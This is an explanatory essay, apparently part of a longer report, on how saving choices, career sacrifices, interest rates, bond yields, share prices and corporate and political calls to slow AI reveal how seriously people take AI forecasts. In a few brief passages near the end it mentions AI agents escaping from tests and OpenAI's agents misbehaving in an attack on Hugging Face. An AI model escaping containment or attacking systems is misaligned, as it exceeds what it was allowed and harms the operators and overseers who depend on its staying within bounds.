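Actions that require a large sacrifice, such as turning down a salary, spending a pension or halting a training run, are better evidence of how seriously someone takes a forecast than worry expressed in a survey, which requires none. They are also harder to study. Most of the evidence on AI consists of anecdotes and correlations, and the most revealing experiment concerns an older prediction of the end of the world.

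### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

People have little reason to save if they expect to die before they can use the money. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, looked for this effect in the American economy after the Second World War. He added measures of the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard statistical model of saving, expecting people to save less when war seemed more likely.

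*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* used Gallup surveys to compare 20 mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Net private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher, after allowing for other influences.

That effect looks too large. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites polls in which 52% of Americans in 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more, compared with 29% in 1989. If the pattern across countries also held over time, this 23-point fall should have raised American saving by about nine percentage points. Instead, American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Many other things affected saving in the 1980s, but the pattern across countries may also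 be due to some other difference between them that is correlated with fear of war.

Russett and Slemrod compared individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who considered nuclear war more likely were more often drawing down their savings, and they planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. This held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The correlation doesn't establish that expecting war made people save less, because gloomy people may both expect war and neglect their savings, and the controls account only for the gloom that the survey measured.

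Fear of AI could raise or lower saving. People who expect extinction have less reason to save, but people who expect to lose their jobs have more, and Shumer told his readers to build up their savings. The national saving rate could therefore stay the same even if fear of AI led some people to save more and others to save less.

### Money before or after the end of the world

Some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered members of the group varying amounts of real money, payable either before or after that date.

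Someone who chooses $5 today over $500 in a month must think they have less than about a 1% chance of getting any use out of the $500, unless they are extraordinarily impatient or don't trust the researchers to pay. People can profess a belief out of loyalty to a group or to get attention, but it is expensive to keep choosing the $5 for those reasons. Camping's followers mostly stuck to their belief, and larger payments due after the date did little to sway them.

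The researchers varied the prizes in this experiment, but they measured a belief that people already held. They didn't test whether hearing a prophecy changes how anyone lives.

The same method would be much less informative about most people who fear AI. Someone who puts the chance of extinction before the payment date at 10% should prefer $5 today to anything under about $5.56 later, but ordinary impatience could easily produce the same choice. At 90%, they should require at least $50 later. Choices between money now and money later can therefore reveal near-certainty, but they do little to distinguish a 10% fear from none at all. It is consistent for someone with a 10% fear to keep paying into a pension because, by their own estimate, they have a 90% chance of needing the money.

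### Jobs, degrees and crossing the road

In October 2026, Marketplace, an American business news programme, interviewed people at a picnic in San Francisco about slowing AI down. The organiser chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that staff from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal.

One guest, Matthew Khoriaty, had recently turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit for a third of the pay. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches AI agents at a software company, was questioning her plans for a PhD. Elliot Callender had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, the sort of sustained effort that the gloomy message in the climate experiment did not encourage.

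Callender also said that he now steps onto crosswalks while cars are still approaching. He thinks saving ten seconds is worth a one-in-100-million chance of being hit, but that it wouldn't be if he had a lot more time left to live. His arithmetic is right. Assuming a collision would kill him, the risk would shorten his life by about 13 seconds on average if he otherwise had 40 years left, and by less than two seconds if he had five. The expected loss would equal the ten seconds saved if he had about 32 years left.

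Callender's estimate of the risk is probably too low. About 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, and if the average American crosses a road twice a day, that is about three deaths per 100 million crossings. Most of those crossings presumably don't involve walking in front of a car. Even at that rate, risking death to save ten seconds makes sense only for someone with less than about 11 years left. The habit also makes sense only if the forecast is very confident. Someone with 40 years ahead of them and a 10% chance of dying by 2030 still has about 36 years left on average, which is too many to justify the habit even by Callender's estimate.

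These anecdotes come from a couple of dozen people who spent a Sunday afternoon at an event about AI risk. They show that some people make sacrifices because of what they expect from AI, but not how many do. Motives are also mixed. Khoriaty said he wanted to reduce the risk to the world, which requires believing that his work can help as well as that the danger is real, and he may simply prefer the fellowship to Amazon.

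A survey that asked people whether AI had "affected their plans" would probably get too many yeses. A better survey would ask about specific decisions, such as declining a job offer, dropping a course or changing pension contributions, and ask the same people again after their AI timelines had changed.

### Why expecting doom or riches should raise interest rates

Prices in financial markets reflect the choices of a huge number of savers, most of whom will never attend an event about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these prices can help forecast when transformative AI will arrive. They use the real interest rate, which is the interest rate on a loan minus inflation.

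People who expect to be dead have no use for savings. People who expect to be much richer would rather spend some of their future wealth now, when money is tighter. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises. A standard approximation, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + m + γ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the chance of extinction each year, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth with no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. Adding a 5% annual chance of extinction raises it to 8%. If people instead expect no extinction risk and growth of 30% a year, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate is 31%.

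Some evidence supports the theoretical link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues call this only a correlation, and add evidence from inflation forecasts in 89 countries.

In the forum essay that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They wrote this well before the events that alarmed forecasters in 2026.

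Long-term interest rates are a poor way to detect a moderate fear of extinction. Suppose all lenders came to share Coxon's view that there is a 10% chance of everyone dying by the end of 2030, and expected no danger after that. To break even on average, they would want repayments about 11% larger. That adds 2.7 percentage points a year to the rate on a four-year loan but only 0.35 points on a 30-year loan, a change that ordinary economic news could easily hide. Rates on shorter loans would show the fear much more clearly, though central banks have more influence over them.

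Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This matters if AI brings new products as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 30 years of healthy life in 2040 might save more for it, even if they expect to be rich by then.

People might also save more in order to own part of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of them. Households therefore compete for wealth beforehand, and interest rates in the model rise substantially. Chow and colleagues also expect rates to rise, but because people want to save less, so even a clear rise wouldn't show what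 kind of AI future people expected.

### What bond yields did

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined the yields on American government bonds around the dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released major models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025.

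Bond yields fell around AI model releases. For some bonds, the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point, and it lasted roughly six weeks. A drop of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The declines began before the releases, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Many other things move bond markets, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates drawn from the same years. The p-value, corrected for testing many bonds at once, was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release and 0.132 for a window of 30 days. A second test, which shifted the bond data forwards and backwards in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150. This is moderately good evidence that yields fell around releases, but the windows overlap heavily because more than half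 of the releases came in 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public. The date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases where it moved earlier. So investors and forecasters seem to react to some of the same news, but this correlation doesn't show that anyone bought bonds because a forecast had changed.

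Yields fell, but under the theory they should have risen if news of faster AI progress made investors expect either extinction or extremely fast growth. Under the Ramsey rule with γ set at 2, the fall after the average release corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth or 0.098 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. The second figure is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth, but not the chance of an extreme outcome, by γ.

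In an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi show that the extreme outcomes "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (the end of material scarcity) have identical effects on asset prices in their model, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. So we couldn't tell from bond yields, even if their response were measured perfectly, whether investors had become less afraid or less hopeful.

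Yields might also have fallen for reasons that the simple rule leaves out. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and the blogger thetwocents point out that faster growth brings the U.S. government far more tax revenue while adding little to its spending. This makes its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower return. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. At that rate, the 0.09-point drop they cite for an earlier set of releases would require only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth.

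That would make falling yields a sign of optimism about AI. It assumes that Congress wouldn't return the windfall through tax cuts, though thetwocents and colleagues acknowledge that it did so in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi found similar declines in corporate bond yields in the earlier version of their paper. The government's finances don't directly explain those declines, although corporate yields tend to follow government ones.

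The fall in yields may also depend on who gains from AI. A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared closed models, which companies keep to themselves, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. Yields might rise around open releases because investors expect open models to spread growth more widely, or because they consider them more dangerous, since nobody can recall them.

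Bond yields are weak evidence about what investors believe, because changes in yields have many possible explanations. They still suggest that investors think AI matters beyond the profits of AI companies, since government bonds have no direct connection to the industry.

### Anthropic's first day of trading

Share prices are even weaker evidence about fear of extinction. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report on the company, investors pushed them 17% above the IPO price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls the purchase "both perverse and sensible", because investors will profit if the fears are overblown, and nothing will matter if they are right.

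Andrews and Farboodi's model gives a more exact version of this argument. Ignoring differences in risk, a share that will pay $150 in five years costs one and a half times as much as a bond that will pay $100 on the same day. If investors come to believe that there is a 50% chance of nobody being alive to collect, both are worth half as much to them, so the ratio between the prices stays the same. The choice between the two depends only on what investors expect if they survive, so someone who is very afraid of AI can reasonably hold the same portfolio as someone who dismisses the danger.

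Fear of AI should lower the prices of both shares and bonds, but hopes of profit could easily outweigh fear in the price of an AI company's shares. Chow and colleagues therefore consider the effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous. Even good news has an unclear effect, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

A first-day rise is a particularly poor guide, because it compares the market price with the price the company and its banks set beforehand. Since 1980, shares of newly listed American companies have risen by nearly 20% on average on their first day. Anthropic's 17% rise was therefore fairly normal, even for a company whose products are not expected to cause a catastrophe.

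### Calls for a slower pace

Companies and governments often give public reasons for their actions, but those reasons don't establish why they acted. Dario Amodei published his call to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" on 12 September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face and four days after Coxon's post. ETV Bharat describes the essay as a response to mounting concerns about runaway AI. The incidents, the warnings and Amodei's own view of the AI progress curve all came before the essay, so its timing doesn't show which of them prompted it.

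The essay's call to slow down so that safety measures can catch up is more informative, because it makes sense only if capabilities would otherwise stay ahead of those measures, which is a forecast. A company that worried only about agents escaping from tests could build better test environments and continue at full speed. Amodei also argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving much of the progress. The incidents probably made other people more willing to listen, but much of the argument for slowing down rested on extrapolation.

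Pauses in training are easier to connect with incidents than with forecasts. When a company's agents misbehave, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, the company can stop the work involved, fix the safeguards and start again. A forecast of dangerous AI in 2027 doesn't identify which training run to stop or when it would be safe to restart.

Anthropic opened sensitive data to outside reviewers, and a forecast seems to have prompted the decision. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the company began the process behind METR's report earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", though this is the company's own account of its motives. After the review, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was speeding up.

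The speed-up that METR measured was under way while Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was urging the whole industry to slow down. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since his appeal wasn't to Anthropic alone. But so far, the forecast's effect on what Anthropic says and what it lets outsiders see is clearer than its effect on the company's speed.

Politicians have cited forecasts as well. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a new Cabinet-level agency. In November, Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. This is evidence that forecasts affect what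 politicians propose, but not yet that they affect the law, since introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

Sanders was responding to Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had written that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Will Fithian, the statistician who refitted METR's data on time horizons, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate a deal with China.

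### When a forecast speeds up the race

A forecast of rapid AI progress can persuade a company to hurry. A company that pauses for six months could lose its lead if powerful AI is one year away, but the same pause is unlikely to decide who builds it first if it is 20 years away.

An example shows how two companies could both fear a disaster and still race. They are competing for a prize worth 100. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a company that slows down alone has only a 10% chance. Each would lose 200 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one does and 20% if neither does. The table shows the average outcome for one company.

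| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 40 | −20 |
| This company races | 60 | 10 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 10 each when they could have had 40. If its rival is racing, a company gains by slowing down alone only if it would lose more than 800 in a disaster, so a more frightening forecast helps only if it predicts a loss above that. A forecast of more powerful AI also raises the value of winning, and if that value grows in proportion to the loss from a disaster, racing remains just as attractive.

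An agreement to slow down would be worthwhile even if the companies were much less afraid, provided each could check that the other was complying. The need to check compliance is a good argument for putting outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, as Amodei wants. Sam Altman has said he supports giving independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees.

It is hard to measure how much forecasts have sped up AI development. Fisher and Severini plausibly argue that belief in exponential progress drives spending, but companies also invest because customers are already paying for AI.

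The usual argument for an AI race between countries is that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. Critics quoted by Common Dreams compare this to the nuclear arms race and say that China is worried about the same risk. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had expanded its own missile programme.
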